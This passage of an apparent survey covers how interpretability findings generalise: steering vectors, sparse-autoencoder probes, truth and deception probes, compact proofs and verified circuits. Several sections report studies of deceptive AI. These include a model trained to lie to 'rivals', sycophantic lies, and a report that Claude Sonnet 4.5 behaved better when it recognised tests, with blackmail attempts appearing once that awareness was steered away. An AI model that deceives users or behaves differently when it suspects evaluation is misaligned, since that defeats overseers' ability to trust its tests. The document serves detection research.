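The researchers also tested whether the vectors still work when the prompt changes. They took vectors from ordinary prompts and applied them to prompts with an added instruction that encouraged or discouraged the trait. In harder cases, they took vectors from prompts with one instruction and applied them to prompts with the opposite instruction. Across datasets, the rank correlation between steerability in the original and the new setting was 0.891 for Llama and 0.694 for Qwen. Traits that steered well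 in one setting therefore tended to steer well in the other, but the effect was smaller on average in the new setting, particularly for Qwen.

Steering vectors transferred somewhat better when the unsteered model already behaved similarly under both prompts. This is inconvenient because people mostly want steering to produce behaviour that a model would not otherwise show.

Datasets that were easier to steer in Llama also tended to be easier to steer in Qwen (rank correlation 0.769), so whether a trait can be steered depends largely on the dataset. This was a mild test of generalisation, because both models are old and the questions stayed the same. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports two properties of the training data that predict success: the individual differences in internal values between the two behaviours point in roughly the same direction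 as their average, and the values for the two behaviours form clearly separate groups. Researchers can compute both before steering.

### Sparse-autoencoder features against simpler probes

Features from a sparse autoencoder come with descriptions, which makes them easier to test on new data than an unlabelled direction. Many researchers also hoped that a probe built from a few meaningful features would be more robust than one built from raw internal values. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, mainly with the model Gemma-2-9B. For each task, they trained a logistic regression on the features whose average strength differed most between the two classes. They compared this probe with five standard methods applied to the raw values.

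To keep the comparison fair, the researchers simulated someone who picks whichever method does best on validation data and then measures its score on separate test data. Adding the feature-based probes to the options slightly lowered the average test score. These probes also didn't help on average when training examples were scarce, unbalanced or partly mislabelled.

For eight tasks, the researchers also changed the kind of text at test time. They translated some prompts, altered names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters in others, and used harder versions of two language tasks. The feature-based probes often did worse than plain logistic regression on the raw values.

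Kantamneni and colleagues considered two explanations for the drops in AUROC on the new text. The probes might depend on irrelevant features, or the relevant features might themselves fail on that text. When they kept only the feature that a language model judged most relevant, the AUROC rose by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another. These gains were much smaller than the drops, so irrelevant features were not the main cause.

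A feature described as "mentions of living rooms" shows the other problem. It detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English prompts and 0.64 in French ones. When the researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages, the feature was most active on the English version and completely inactive on the French one. "The English phrase 'living room'" would be a more accurate description.

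Another feature separated human-written from AI-written text with an AUROC of 0.82, but it was active mainly on full stops and other punctuation. In that dataset, AI texts more often ended with a full stop and human texts with a space. Logistic regression on the raw values had learned the same shortcut.

These results count against sparse autoencoders as a source of robust probes, but eight tasks cover only a small sample of the possible changes in the data. The results also don't show whether the features help researchers discover things they were not looking for.

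### Truth probes on unfamiliar kinds of lie

Truthfulness is harder to test because it should apply to statements on any subject. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B with five kinds of material: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts within fiction, and descriptions of ethical and unethical behaviour. They also built two sets of lies.

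- **Sycophantic lies.** The researchers first asked the model a science or mathematics question on its own. They then repeated it with a biography of a user who claims expertise and favours a particular answer. If the model dropped its first answer for the user's, they counted this as a lie.
- **Expectation-inverted lies.** The prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user then expects false statements, so the researchers counted true statements as the lies.

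Each probe scored above 0.95 on new examples of its own kind. Probes for any of the first five kinds also worked well on the other four, but scored only about 0.55 on the two sets of lies.

The score of 0.55 on the expectation-inverted test is odd. Because the labels are reversed, a probe that detects literal truth should score near 0, and one that detects whether a statement meets the user's expectations should score near 1. Some of this failure may come from the test's labels, since it is debatable whether a true statement is a lie just because someone asked for a false one.

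A single probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each one. Ying and colleagues conclude that the model has general truth directions, but that training a probe on one kind of statement doesn't find them. The poor transfer therefore refutes the claim that a particular probe detects truth in general, but the model may still have a general truth direction.

To explain which probes transfer, the researchers compared the directions a and b of two probes with a similarity that takes account of the test data's covariance Σ:

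similarity(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

Suppose the internal values have two uncorrelated coordinates with variances of 100 and 1, and two probes have directions a = (1, 3) and b = (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine similarity is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so the probes look nearly opposite. Weighting each coordinate by its variance gives (100 − 9)/(100 + 9) = 0.83, because the probes agree on the coordinate that varies most. The weighted similarity explained 98% of the variation in transfer between datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

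The 98% is less surprising than it looks, because the measure is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. Computing it also requires a probe for the new kind of lie, and therefore labelled examples of that lie. The measure can explain why a probe failed on known data, but it can't predict how a probe will perform on a kind of lie for which nobody has collected examples.

Further training of the model can also change how well a probe generalises. Probes for ordinary true and false statements scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base version of the same model, before chat training, and 0.62 in the chat version. A probe checked on a base model therefore needs to be checked again after chat training.

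Narrow training data also explain failures of deception probes in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026). The probes, tested on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, were fragile when the writing style changed. Training them on varied styles brought the average AUROC on unseen styles to between 0.979 and 0.983.

### One probe with two possible meanings

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) built a game that makes it unusually clear why a probe fails. The prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model should tell allies the truth and give rivals the opposite answer. It replies with one of two letters whose meanings change every round, so the letter alone doesn't reveal the answer.

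With allies, the true bit and the answer the model should give are always the same. A probe trained only on ally rounds could therefore be reading either of them. With rivals they are always opposites, which gives an exact relationship:

AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it answered every rival falsely. A truth probe trained on ally rounds then scored 0.006 on rival rounds, averaged over three training runs. Someone might conclude that the model had stopped representing the truth. But the same probe scored 0.994 at reading the prescribed answer, and a new truth probe trained on both kinds of round scored 1.000 on the same rival rounds. The information was still there. (The new probe also had about twice as many training examples, so the experiment doesn't measure how much of the gain came from removing the ambiguity.)

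The study also shows why a transfer test should not refit the probe. A researcher who saw only the refitted scores could mistake a change in the probe for a change in the model. Jayabahu tested 14 variants of the system prompt on Llama-3.1-8B. When he trained a separate probe on each variant's ally rounds, the scores on rival rounds ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A single fixed probe scored between 0.875 and 1.000. On one variant, both probes classified every held-out ally round correctly, but on the same rival rounds the fixed probe scored 0.986 and the refitted probe scored 0.080.

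A fixed probe can fail as well. Jayabahu wrote another version of the game in which the model must compare two numbers to work out the bit. Probes from the original game scored as low as 0.282 on this version, while probes trained on it reached 1.000 by layer 24. This is one person's study of an artificial game, and in the original version the probe may only be detecting a copy of the prompt. It still clearly shows that a good validation score can leave open what a probe detects.

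### Finding the cause of a failure

A low score on new data has at least four possible causes, and each calls for a different experiment.

| Possible cause | Follow-up experiment | Result that supports this cause |
|---|---|---|
| The label is wrong, and the direction tracks something that coincided with the property in the training data | Test examples where the property and the suspected substitute disagree | The scores follow the substitute |
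| The direction mixes several properties | Vary one property at a time, then retrain on data where they vary independently | Several properties move the original scores, and the retrained probe works on the new data |
| The new data lack the property | Check for the property without using the probe, and retrain a probe on the new data | The check finds no sign of the property, and the retrained probe stays at chance |
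| The model represents or computes the property differently there | Retrain on the new data, then patch the values along the old and the new direction | Only the new direction predicts the behaviour and changes it |

The living-room feature had the wrong label, and the French prompts separated the two candidate labels. Kumar's results fit a mixture of deception and writing style. Some of the sycophancy data may not involve deception, because a model that defers to a user with a doctorate may have changed its estimate instead of lying. To check, researchers could ask the model afterwards what it would advise someone else to answer.

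Retraining the probe on the new data is a sensible first step, since success shows that the information is available. Failure is harder to interpret because the researcher may have chosen the wrong layer. When the model had to infer the bit in Jayabahu's game, even a probe trained on that version stayed at chance through layer 16, then rose to 1.000 in later layers.

A probe trained on two kinds of data may find one direction that the model uses for both, or it may add together two separate directions, much as a search on mixed tasks produced a circuit that combined addition and entity binding. Testing the probe on a third kind of data can help distinguish these cases. Patching is a more direct test because it shows whether the model's behaviour on each kind of data depends on the same direction.

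### Are proxy tasks enough?

If practical tests are this informative, researchers might judge their work by them and worry less about explanations. Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind recommend roughly this in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). They advise researchers to choose a "proxy task", a measurable task on current models that tracks progress towards a real goal, such as detecting deception in future systems. A task is a good proxy if success on it would make researchers think they were closer to the goal.

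The DeepMind team spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders by measures such as reconstruction error, and now think they learned little from those measures. They learned more from testing the prediction that sparse probes would generalise better to new data. The prediction was mostly false, and the team then gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy is informative only if it rules out internal explanations that would pass the proxy but fail at the real goal. They see the poor transfer of sparse-autoencoder probes as an example, because the training data did not determine which features should generalise.

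This objection applies to one of DeepMind's main examples. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic found that its rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had dropped to 0%, because the model had become better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. Subtracting the vector may have revealed how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, or it may have disturbed the model and caused the bad behaviour. The rise fits both explanations, but only the first would make 8% a useful estimate of behaviour in real use.

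Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that side effects are hard to exclude. They also report that several vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it attempt blackmail. A useful experiment would apply the vector in situations the model already treats as real. If the vector only removes the model's suspicion that it is being tested, behaviour there should hardly change. Unrelated vectors of the same size would provide a control.

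But Joshi and colleagues' condition is too strong when researchers can sample the cases they care about. Suppose a probe is right on 950 of 1,000 cases drawn at random from its actual use. Its estimated accuracy is 95%, with a standard error of √(0.95 × 0.05/1,000), or 0.7 percentage points. This estimate holds for further cases from the same source, whichever feature the probe detects. Their objection applies when the cases of interest differ from those sampled, as they do for DeepMind's main goal, since nobody can sample the behaviour of future models.

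Analysing what the training data can distinguish doesn't always predict whether a probe will fail on new data. In two of Jayabahu's models, which gave rivals the same answer whatever the secret bit was, the probe trained only on ally rounds had the same ambiguous labels but scored 0.815 and 0.969 on rival rounds. The analysis identified a risk of failure, but only the test on rival rounds showed whether the probe would fail. Joshi and colleagues also explained the sparse-autoencoder result after others had measured it, so their explanation is weak evidence that their framework would have predicted the result.

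The two sides disagree less in practice than they seem to. Google DeepMind warns that researchers can overfit to a proxy, as with a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, and recommends testing on different data. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that endorses the pragmatic approach, also warns that a proxy drifts from the real goal as researchers optimise for it. Both sides should accept a proxy task that includes cases where the most plausible rival explanation would fail. They differ more on whether to work out those explanations first or to start testing and look for them when something fails.

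A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* raises a different objection, arguing that asking for results within about ten years discourages the open-ended curiosity behind most major discoveries. This objection is about which research to fund or pursue, not what a successful proxy task proves.

### Useful tools with false explanations, and the reverse

Even success on varied new data doesn't establish how a model works. Ying and colleagues separated a general truth direction from directions that work for only one kind of statement, and steered Llama-3.1-8B along each of them on 1,024 factual questions. They measured the log-probability of the right answer minus that of a plausible wrong one. Most of the specific directions increased this difference, with an average change of +0.05, or about a 5% increase in the odds of the right answer. The general direction reduced the difference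 by 0.07.

The general direction is therefore the better detector, but this experiment gives no evidence that the model relies on it to answer truthfully. The specific directions influence answers but are nearly useless for detecting other kinds of falsehood. Factual questions may favour the specific directions because most of them came from factual data, so a fairer comparison would also steer the model on sycophantic prompts.

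Jayabahu found a larger gap between reading and steering. In the trained Gemma model, one direction identified the secret bit perfectly, but adding it to the activations made at most 2 of 1,000 answers to rivals truthful. A direction that works perfectly as a probe can therefore steer very poorly. The test does not prove that the model ignores the direction, because he added the same vector on every round, whatever the bit was.

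A false explanation can also appear correct on many new datasets. The punctuation feature will keep detecting AI-written text wherever such text is more likely to end with a full stop, even though the feature does not recognise AI writing itself. Conversely, the other feature may be accurately described as "active on the English phrase 'living room'" and still be useless to a French-speaking user.

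## Proof over a stated range of inputs

Testing a finding on new data covers only the inputs that someone tries. If n random tests produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be 0.03%. In a domain of 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, that would be roughly 5,000 failures. A proof removes this uncertainty because it covers every input in a stated domain. In Q(model, inputs, intervention, measure), the inputs are then the whole domain, but the model is still one network with fixed weights.

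The simplest proof is to run the model on every input, which quickly becomes impractical as the range grows. A shorter proof has to cover many inputs at once, which requires knowing something about how the model works.

### Compact proofs for a small transformer

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether a mechanistic explanation can shorten a proof. Their task was max-of-K, in which a model reads K whole numbers and outputs the largest. In the main experiments K was 4 and the numbers ran from 0 to 63, which gives the 16.8 million inputs above. They trained 151 one-layer transformers from different random seeds, each with one attention head and no MLP block. The models' average accuracy was 99.92%.

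They interpreted one of these models by standard methods and then confirmed that the same account fits all 151. The head attends more to larger numbers, almost regardless of their order, and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. If the input is (49, 49, 50, 49), the 50 gets 3.4/(3.4 + 3), or 53%, of the attention. If the other numbers are 45, it gets over 99%.

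Each proof has two parts. One is a procedure C that takes a model's weights and returns a number. The other is a mathematical argument that, for any weights this architecture can have,

C(weights) ≤ accuracy of the model with those weights

Running C on a particular model then gives a guaranteed lower bound on its accuracy. The length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations that C needs. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 versions of C and ran them on the 151 models, and they checked the technique on another 604 models with other values of K. These are some of the results:

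| What C does | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the model on every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Checks only simplified inputs | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also avoids looping over triples of numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, without the averaging trick described below | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Also approximates two parts of the model by their main patterns | 2²¹ | 61.0% |
| The same, with a cruder bound on what the approximations leave out | 2²² | 0.0003% |

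The proof with simplified inputs takes about four million times fewer operations than running the model on every input. For the input (10, 30, 50, 20), C checks simplified inputs that keep the maximum (50) and the final number (20) and use at most one other number from the original, such as (50, 10, 10, 20) and (50, 30, 30, 20). The head's output is a weighted average, so if the model is right on all the simplified inputs, it must also be right on the original. If it gets any of them wrong, C counts the original as an error, even though the model may answer it correctly. The proof therefore guarantees an accuracy of only 95.3%, compared with the true accuracy of 99.92%.

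### How understanding tightens the bound

The averaging trick shows how knowledge of the model can improve a bound without making the proof longer. Suppose the model's margin of success is f(x, y) + g(y, z), and C has only enough compute to examine two variables at a time. In an invented example, f is 0 when y = 0 and 10 when y = 1, while g is 10 when y = 0 and 0 when y = 1. The true sum is always 10, but minimising f and g separately gives a bound of 0, because the two minima use different values of y. A researcher who knows that g depends mainly on y can move g's average for each y into f. The first term is then 10 for both values of y and the second is 0, so the bound is 10.

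C has to set whatever the explanation leaves out to the values that would hurt performance most, which Gross and colleagues call "pessimal ablation". These worst-case assumptions add up. If 100 unexplained terms are each +1 or −1 at random, their sum is typically about 10 in size, but a proof has to allow for 100 unless it can rule out that they all have the same sign.

This happened even in the one-layer model. In the matrix that determines attention, one pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next, so approximating the matrix by that pattern alone causes little error. But the matrix is a product of several others. When the researchers approximated each of those separately and assumed the worst combination of errors, the error bound became orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why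 such errors cancel in practice.

At a fixed proof length, models that fitted the one-pattern description better tended to have tighter bounds, though the clearest of these trends explained only 41% of the variation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a general way to grade an explanation's accuracy and simplicity. The grade must account for proof length, because running the model on every input gives the tightest bound and requires no explanation.

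### Harder tasks since 2024

Later researchers extended compact proofs to modular addition and other group operations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) reports useful bounds for a large fraction of the models studied. Many of the remaining models did not fit the proposed explanation, so a failed proof can help show where a finding stops generalising.

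*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) tries to extend the idea to crosscoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but cover several layers. It leaves open how to turn that understanding into a formal proof. The tasks have become harder, but the models with proofs are still small.

### Axioms for matching an explanation to a network

A compact proof bounds a model's accuracy without checking that each step of the explanation matches a step in the network. In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) propose axioms for checking this match. The researcher writes the explanation as a program and divides the program and the network into the same number of steps. A function α translates the network's internal values into the program's variables, and a function γ translates them back. Each axiom must hold with probability at least 1 − ε on a random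 input.

| Axiom | Requirement at every step |
|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | The program, run from the start, reaches the same state as the network |
| Component equivalence | The program's step, given the network's previous state, produces the network's next state |
| Prefix replaceability | Replacing all the network's steps so far with the program's leaves the answer unchanged |
| Component replaceability | Replacing only this step leaves the answer unchanged |

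The prefix versions are needed because errors accumulate. If each of ten steps is wrong on 5% of inputs, the whole program could be wrong on as many as 50%. Palumbo and colleagues also suggest two informal axioms about compiling the program back into a network, but leave them for future work.

They tested the four axioms on a two-layer transformer that solves 2-SAT. The model reads ten conditions, such as "x₀ or not x₁", and decides whether some assignment of true and false to five variables satisfies them all. It is 99.76% accurate. According to their explanation, the first layer turns the text into a list of conditions, and 34 neurons in the second layer test those conditions against possible assignments. The model answers "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is active enough.

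In the simpler of two descriptions of the neurons, each neuron responds to any of a set of assignments. The other description uses small decision trees, which allow more complicated rules.

| Upper bound on the error rate ε | Simple rules | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting which neurons are active | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Predicting the model's answer | 0.29% | 1.28% |

The simple rules predict the answer better than the other account does but predict the neurons much worse, so a researcher who compared only outputs would have preferred the less accurate account of the internals.

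Each of these figures is a statistical bound, the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval estimated from a test set. The program's first step matched the network on all 80,000 test formulas, so its reported ε of 0.0000374 is the 3/n from above. The paper also reports no mismatches in its check of an earlier explanation of a network that adds numbers modulo 113. That task has only 113² = 12,769 possible inputs, so an exhaustive check would have been easy.

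The axioms also depend on what counts as a match. For the addition network, Palumbo and colleagues treated two intermediate states as equal if they had the same effect on later steps. When they instead rounded the values to one decimal place, ε for that step rose to 1.

One part of the 2-SAT analysis covers every possible formula, up to 10²⁰ in total. An attention score in the first layer is a sum of terms that depend only on the tokens and their positions. Palumbo and colleagues combined the lowest possible score for one token with the highest possible scores for all the others to get a minimum attention weight that holds for every formula. For the final token, which can attend to 41 positions, they derived weights between 0.0209 and 0.0285, so its attention is always close to uniform (1/41 ≈ 0.0244).

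They also used Z3, an automated solver, to check exhaustively whether their neuron rules evaluate all such formulas correctly. This check covers only the written rules, and the evidence on whether the network follows them is statistical.

### Circuits with guarantees over regions of inputs

Most circuit research tests faithfulness on a finite set of inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, search for circuits that provably match the full network over a continuous region. They use image models, whose inputs can vary continuously. If G is the full network, C the circuit and x a reference image, their input guarantee is

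|score from C on z − score from G on z| ≤ δ, for every image z whose values all lie within r of x

The score is the logit of the correct class, or the model's output if it predicts a number. To check the guarantee, a verification program takes the circuit and the network, joined at a shared input, and tries to bound the difference between their scores over the whole input region. The search for a circuit starts with the full network and removes one component at a time, as long as the program can still certify the result.

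A second guarantee covers the intervention. It holds when the components outside the circuit are set to any combination of values they could have for images in the region, rather than to zeros or averages. This partly answers the objection that a circuit's score depends on one arbitrary choice of ablation.

The four networks are tiny, with 8 to 72 components each. These components are neurons in the digit model and convolutional filters (small pattern detectors) in the others. Each circuit covers three images and the inputs close to them. Hadad and colleagues compared the certified circuits with ordinary ones, which the same search finds by testing only the three images.

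| Task | Components | Ordinary circuits that hold over the region | Time per ordinary circuit | Time per certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 72 | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 2,971 s |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 991 s |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 31 | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 612 s |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 180 s |

The certified circuits hold in 100% of cases by construction and are only slightly larger on average. The ordinary circuits' poor results are more informative, because the regions are very small. In Hadad and colleagues' traffic-sign example, the original and altered images look almost identical.

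Getting the guarantee over interventions took even longer, about 90 minutes per circuit on the photographs. When the verifier checked the ordinary circuits on the photographs, it ran out of time in 31% of cases, and the comparison excludes those cases.

Wider regions require larger circuits, and a circuit that contains nearly the whole network explains very little, however strong its guarantee. On the digit model, increasing r from 0.01 to 0.05 raised the average certified circuit from 15.8 to 28.8 neurons, out of 31 by the researchers' count (the layer sizes they give add up to 34). On the taxiing model, r = 0.01 already required 7.9 of the 8 filters.

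*Certified Circuits* (2026) certifies that the same components would be chosen after a limited number of edits to the dataset used to find them. The certificate relies on random sampling, so it holds only with a stated level of confidence. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses a solver to check whether a circuit makes the same decisions as a symbolic program throughout a declared domain. If the circuit is too hard to encode, the solver checks a symbolic stand-in, and the proof applies to the stand-in rather than the circuit.

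### What a proof leaves open

Hadad and colleagues' guarantee holds for every image in the region, but the compact proofs bound only an average over the domain. A guarantee of 95.3% leaves about 790,000 of the 16.8 million inputs uncertified.

A proof for one network doesn't extend to a retrained one. Gross and colleagues' general argument is valid for any weights, but the bound comes from running the program C on each model. This is a small limitation in their case, because 2²⁵ operations take a computer well under a second and the bound was similar in all 151 models (a standard deviation of 0.9 points). The similar bounds are good evidence that the finding generalises across seeds, but they don't prove a bound for a model trained with a new seed.

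Some theorems cover every possible set of weights. *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* (2026) establishes how many attention heads a one-layer transformer needs to represent certain Boolean functions. Such a result shows the limits of what a network could compute, but doesn't show what any particular network has learned.

Choosing the domain is often the hardest part. Wang and colleagues' 15 templates, with two name orders and 100 names, give 297,000 combinations. If there were 20 places and 20 objects, there would be about 119 million prompts, few enough to run GPT-2 Small on all of them. Running the model on all of them would give the circuit's exact average score over that domain, but it would not reveal the circuit's failure on DoubleIO prompts, which are outside the domain.

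A proof also doesn't show that an explanation is the only one. The small XOR network, for example, has 85 perfect circuits. More than one circuit can remain even after rejecting those with removable parts. Hadad and colleagues give a toy network that combines six components by XOR and always outputs its second input, x₂. One component copies x₂. Two others compute x₁ and (x₁ XOR x₂), and combining them also gives x₂. Both circuits are correct on every possible input, and neither works if any part is removed. Choosing the smaller circuit gives a unique answer here, but the smallest circuit doesn't necessarily describe how the full network reaches its output.

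### Could such proofs work for large language models?

There are reasons to expect progress. In max-of-K, partial understanding reduced the work by a factor of millions while lowering the guaranteed accuracy by less than five points. Hadad and colleagues note that verification programs are improving rapidly, which would directly benefit their method. AI systems can also write proofs for Lean, a programming language in which a small trusted program checks every step, though in the study of attention heads a human expert still had to confirm that the formal statements meant what the researchers intended. A proof could also be useful if it covered only one circuit on a limited set of prompts, rather than a whole language model.

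The obstacles are larger, in my view of the evidence, than faster software alone can remove.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁷⁰ prompts of 15 tokens. That is too many to check one by one, so a proof about prompts in general depends almost entirely on the quality of the explanation. But researchers' explanations of language models leave much unexplained, and worst-case errors already ruined some bounds in a model with one layer. Gross and colleagues' models also lacked MLP blocks and normalisation, which language models have. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that compact proofs and verified circuit discovery both still operate on small models because they are hard to scale to modern transformers.

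A proof also needs a formal statement of what to prove. "Outputs the largest number" is easy to formalise, but nobody has a comparable definition of honesty. It is also unclear what should replace Hadad and colleagues' region of nearby images when the input is text, since changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning.

Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case assumptions about the unexplained parts with estimates of their typical behaviour. This would avoid much of the compounding, but the result would no longer be a guarantee for every input. To be worth using, it would need an advantage over ordinary random testing, such as predicting failures too rare to appear in a sample.

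## How to report the two verdicts separately

Re-running an experiment, changing the analysis, testing new models and proving a bound support different claims, so calling a finding "verified" is ambiguous. A clearer report gives one verdict on the result and a separate verdict on each setting someone wants to extend the finding to.

### The procedure

1. State the result, including the model, inputs, intervention, measure and sampling error.
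2. State the finding and its scope, including whether it should hold at every setting, at most of them or on average.
3. Name the target settings before testing any of them.
4. Fix what would count as the same mechanism there, with a pass mark.
5. Run the transfer test without refitting, alongside a matched random control.
6. Give one verdict on the result (confirmed, not confirmed or unchecked) and one on each target setting (passed, failed or untested).

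For the first step, *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) defines the reported quantity as the expected value of a bounded score over stated distributions of inputs and interventions. The method's error bounds stay valid even if researchers monitor the score and use it to decide when to stop, a practice that would make an ordinary confidence interval too narrow. On IOI circuits in GPT-2 Small, some apparent differences between methods had no statistical support.

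The third step prevents researchers from trying ten settings and then presenting the four that worked as the finding's scope. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, a study of IOI circuits, Mahale (2026) took this precaution by recording the analysis plan before the main run and drafting two abstracts, one for each possible outcome. Mahale has also already defined what would count as a replication or a refutation in a follow-up on Pythia-160M, which has not yet run.

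The fourth step is the hardest when the target is another model. Suppose the finding is that S-inhibition heads turn attention away from the repeated name, and the target is a retrained copy of GPT-2 Small. Head numbers don't carry over, so the researcher needs a rule for finding the heads, such as taking the four that attend most strongly from the last token to the repeated name. The mechanism might then count as the same if ablating those heads lowers the logit difference by at least 1. This is a functional criterion, the minimum on Trott's list of correspondences between models.

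"Without refitting" means that this rule and the pass mark stay fixed, even though the rule picks out different heads in each network. If the researcher adjusts the rule until it passes, a pass may show only that the rule is flexible.

The control in this example would be sets of four random heads from the same layers. If ablating the S-inhibition heads lowers the logit difference by 1.2 and ablating random heads lowers it by 1.1, the S-inhibition heads pass the mark, but the drop is almost no evidence that they matter more than other heads in those layers. *MechRL* (2026) uses a similar control for whole circuits, replacing the circuit with a random one of the same size to check that the choice of connections matters.

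Mahale's study shows why real and random circuits should be compared at equal size. Mahale ran circuit searches with 15,840 combinations of settings, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement, such as "late layers, few components". Pairs of these circuits got different statements 73.2% of the time, compared with 67.7% for random circuits with the same mix of sizes, so the real circuits looked less consistent than random ones. But a random circuit with 1,000 or more connections includes nearly every component, so all such circuits get the same statement. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, the statements differed 27.5% of the time for real circuits and 42.3% for random ones.

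### Existing schemes

Joshi and colleagues end their paper with a one-page checklist for interpretability claims. Researchers write down:

- the estimand
- the rung of the causal ladder that their method reaches
- the rung that their claim requires
- whether the method's rung is at least as high as the claim's
- the alternative explanations they have not ruled out
- what they varied to test robustness
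- where the claim applies, and where it doesn't

The last item is the most useful for generalisation. Its example limits a claim to subject-verb agreement in English in GPT-2 Small, and excludes other languages, larger models and different tasks. The checklist covers the first two steps of the procedure well, but it has no pass mark and does not require researchers to name target settings in advance, so someone can complete it without running a transfer test.

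Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, propose a similar disclosure rule, under which researchers would list the assumptions behind a causal claim, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if the assumptions failed. Lin and Liu audited ten papers and found none with a section on such assumptions. Two human coders also found none in a second audit of 30 papers, though some of their other counts depended on the coding rules.

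Bugaud's *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* comes closest to the full procedure. Researchers register a prediction and test it on new models, then intervene on the proposed mechanism with controls, and finally test whether the claim transfers with all settings frozen. Bugaud applied this to a mechanism in small recurrent networks, and the prediction had an AUROC of 0.97 on 300 newly trained models. Thirteen of 15 candidate hypotheses failed their pre-registered thresholds, which is good evidence that the thresholds were a real test. Training 300 new copies is feasible for small networks but not for large language models.

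### The Mechanistic Validity framework

Mechanistic Validity, a website about evaluating claims about circuits, has the most detailed scheme. It sorts claims into five tiers of evidence, from "proposed" to "validated". The middle tiers depend largely on four criteria, which Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts* defines roughly as follows:

| Criterion | What researchers must show |
|---|---|
| Necessity | Ablating the mechanism changes the behaviour more than ablating a random set of the same size |
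| Sufficiency | The mechanism reproduces the behaviour, within a stated tolerance, when it operates alone or nearly alone |
| Specificity | Ablating the mechanism affects this behaviour much more than unrelated ones |
| Consistency | The result recurs across at least two of three variations: prompt templates, ablation methods and random seeds |

The definitions are sensible, but the site is not an authority. Its main pages list no author, and there is no sign of a published paper or peer review. One page lists its last update as 16 May 2026. Another, *Style Examples*, contains leftover formatting samples, which suggests the site is still a draft.

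The site is also inconsistent. *Verdicts* ranks "triangulated" above "mechanistically supported", while *The Five Validity Types* reverses the order. *The Five Validity Types* also states that no published paper has reached the top tier, but *Case Studies* places two claims in it, one about modular addition and one about how small models pack features together.

The site's case study of IOI contains a more serious mistake. In places it presents 87% as the fall in logit difference from ablating the circuit, but Wang and colleagues' 87% is the share of the logit difference that remains after ablating everything *outside* the circuit. Ablating the circuit would test necessity, while ablating everything else tests sufficiency, so the site presents one measurement as evidence for both.

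Even without these errors, a single tier would be a poor way to report generalisation. Researchers can assess necessity, sufficiency and specificity in the original setting, but consistency concerns other settings. A claim can meet the consistency criterion with new templates and a second ablation method, both used on the same trained network. The "triangulated" tier also requires either two new kinds of prompt or two model sizes, so a claim could reach it without anyone testing a second model.

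*Verdicts* also recommends recording the strongest evidence, the weakest evidence, the main gap and the scope. This record is more informative than the tier, and researchers can adopt it without accepting the rest of the framework. They could take better-established criteria from *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, a NeurIPS 2024 paper that tests whether a circuit preserves the behaviour, how far the behaviour is localised in it, and whether it has removable parts. Of six published circuits, the hard-coded ones matched the ideal, and those found in trained transformers met the criteria to varying degrees. These tests use the original setting, so they provide little evidence about transfer.

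### A record for the IOI circuit

Applied to IOI, the procedure gives the following record.

| Check | Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-execution | The circuit alone gives about 87% of GPT-2 Small's logit difference | Nainani and colleagues measured 89.5% on ordinary IOI prompts | Tested and passed |
| Ablation method | The score stays near 87% under other reasonable ablations | Miller and colleagues found a median well over 100% when they ablated connections instead of heads | Tested and failed |
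| Prompt variants | The same heads and connections match the model when both names repeat | Nainani and colleagues measured 128.5% on DoubleIO and 258.6% on TripleIO | Tested and failed |
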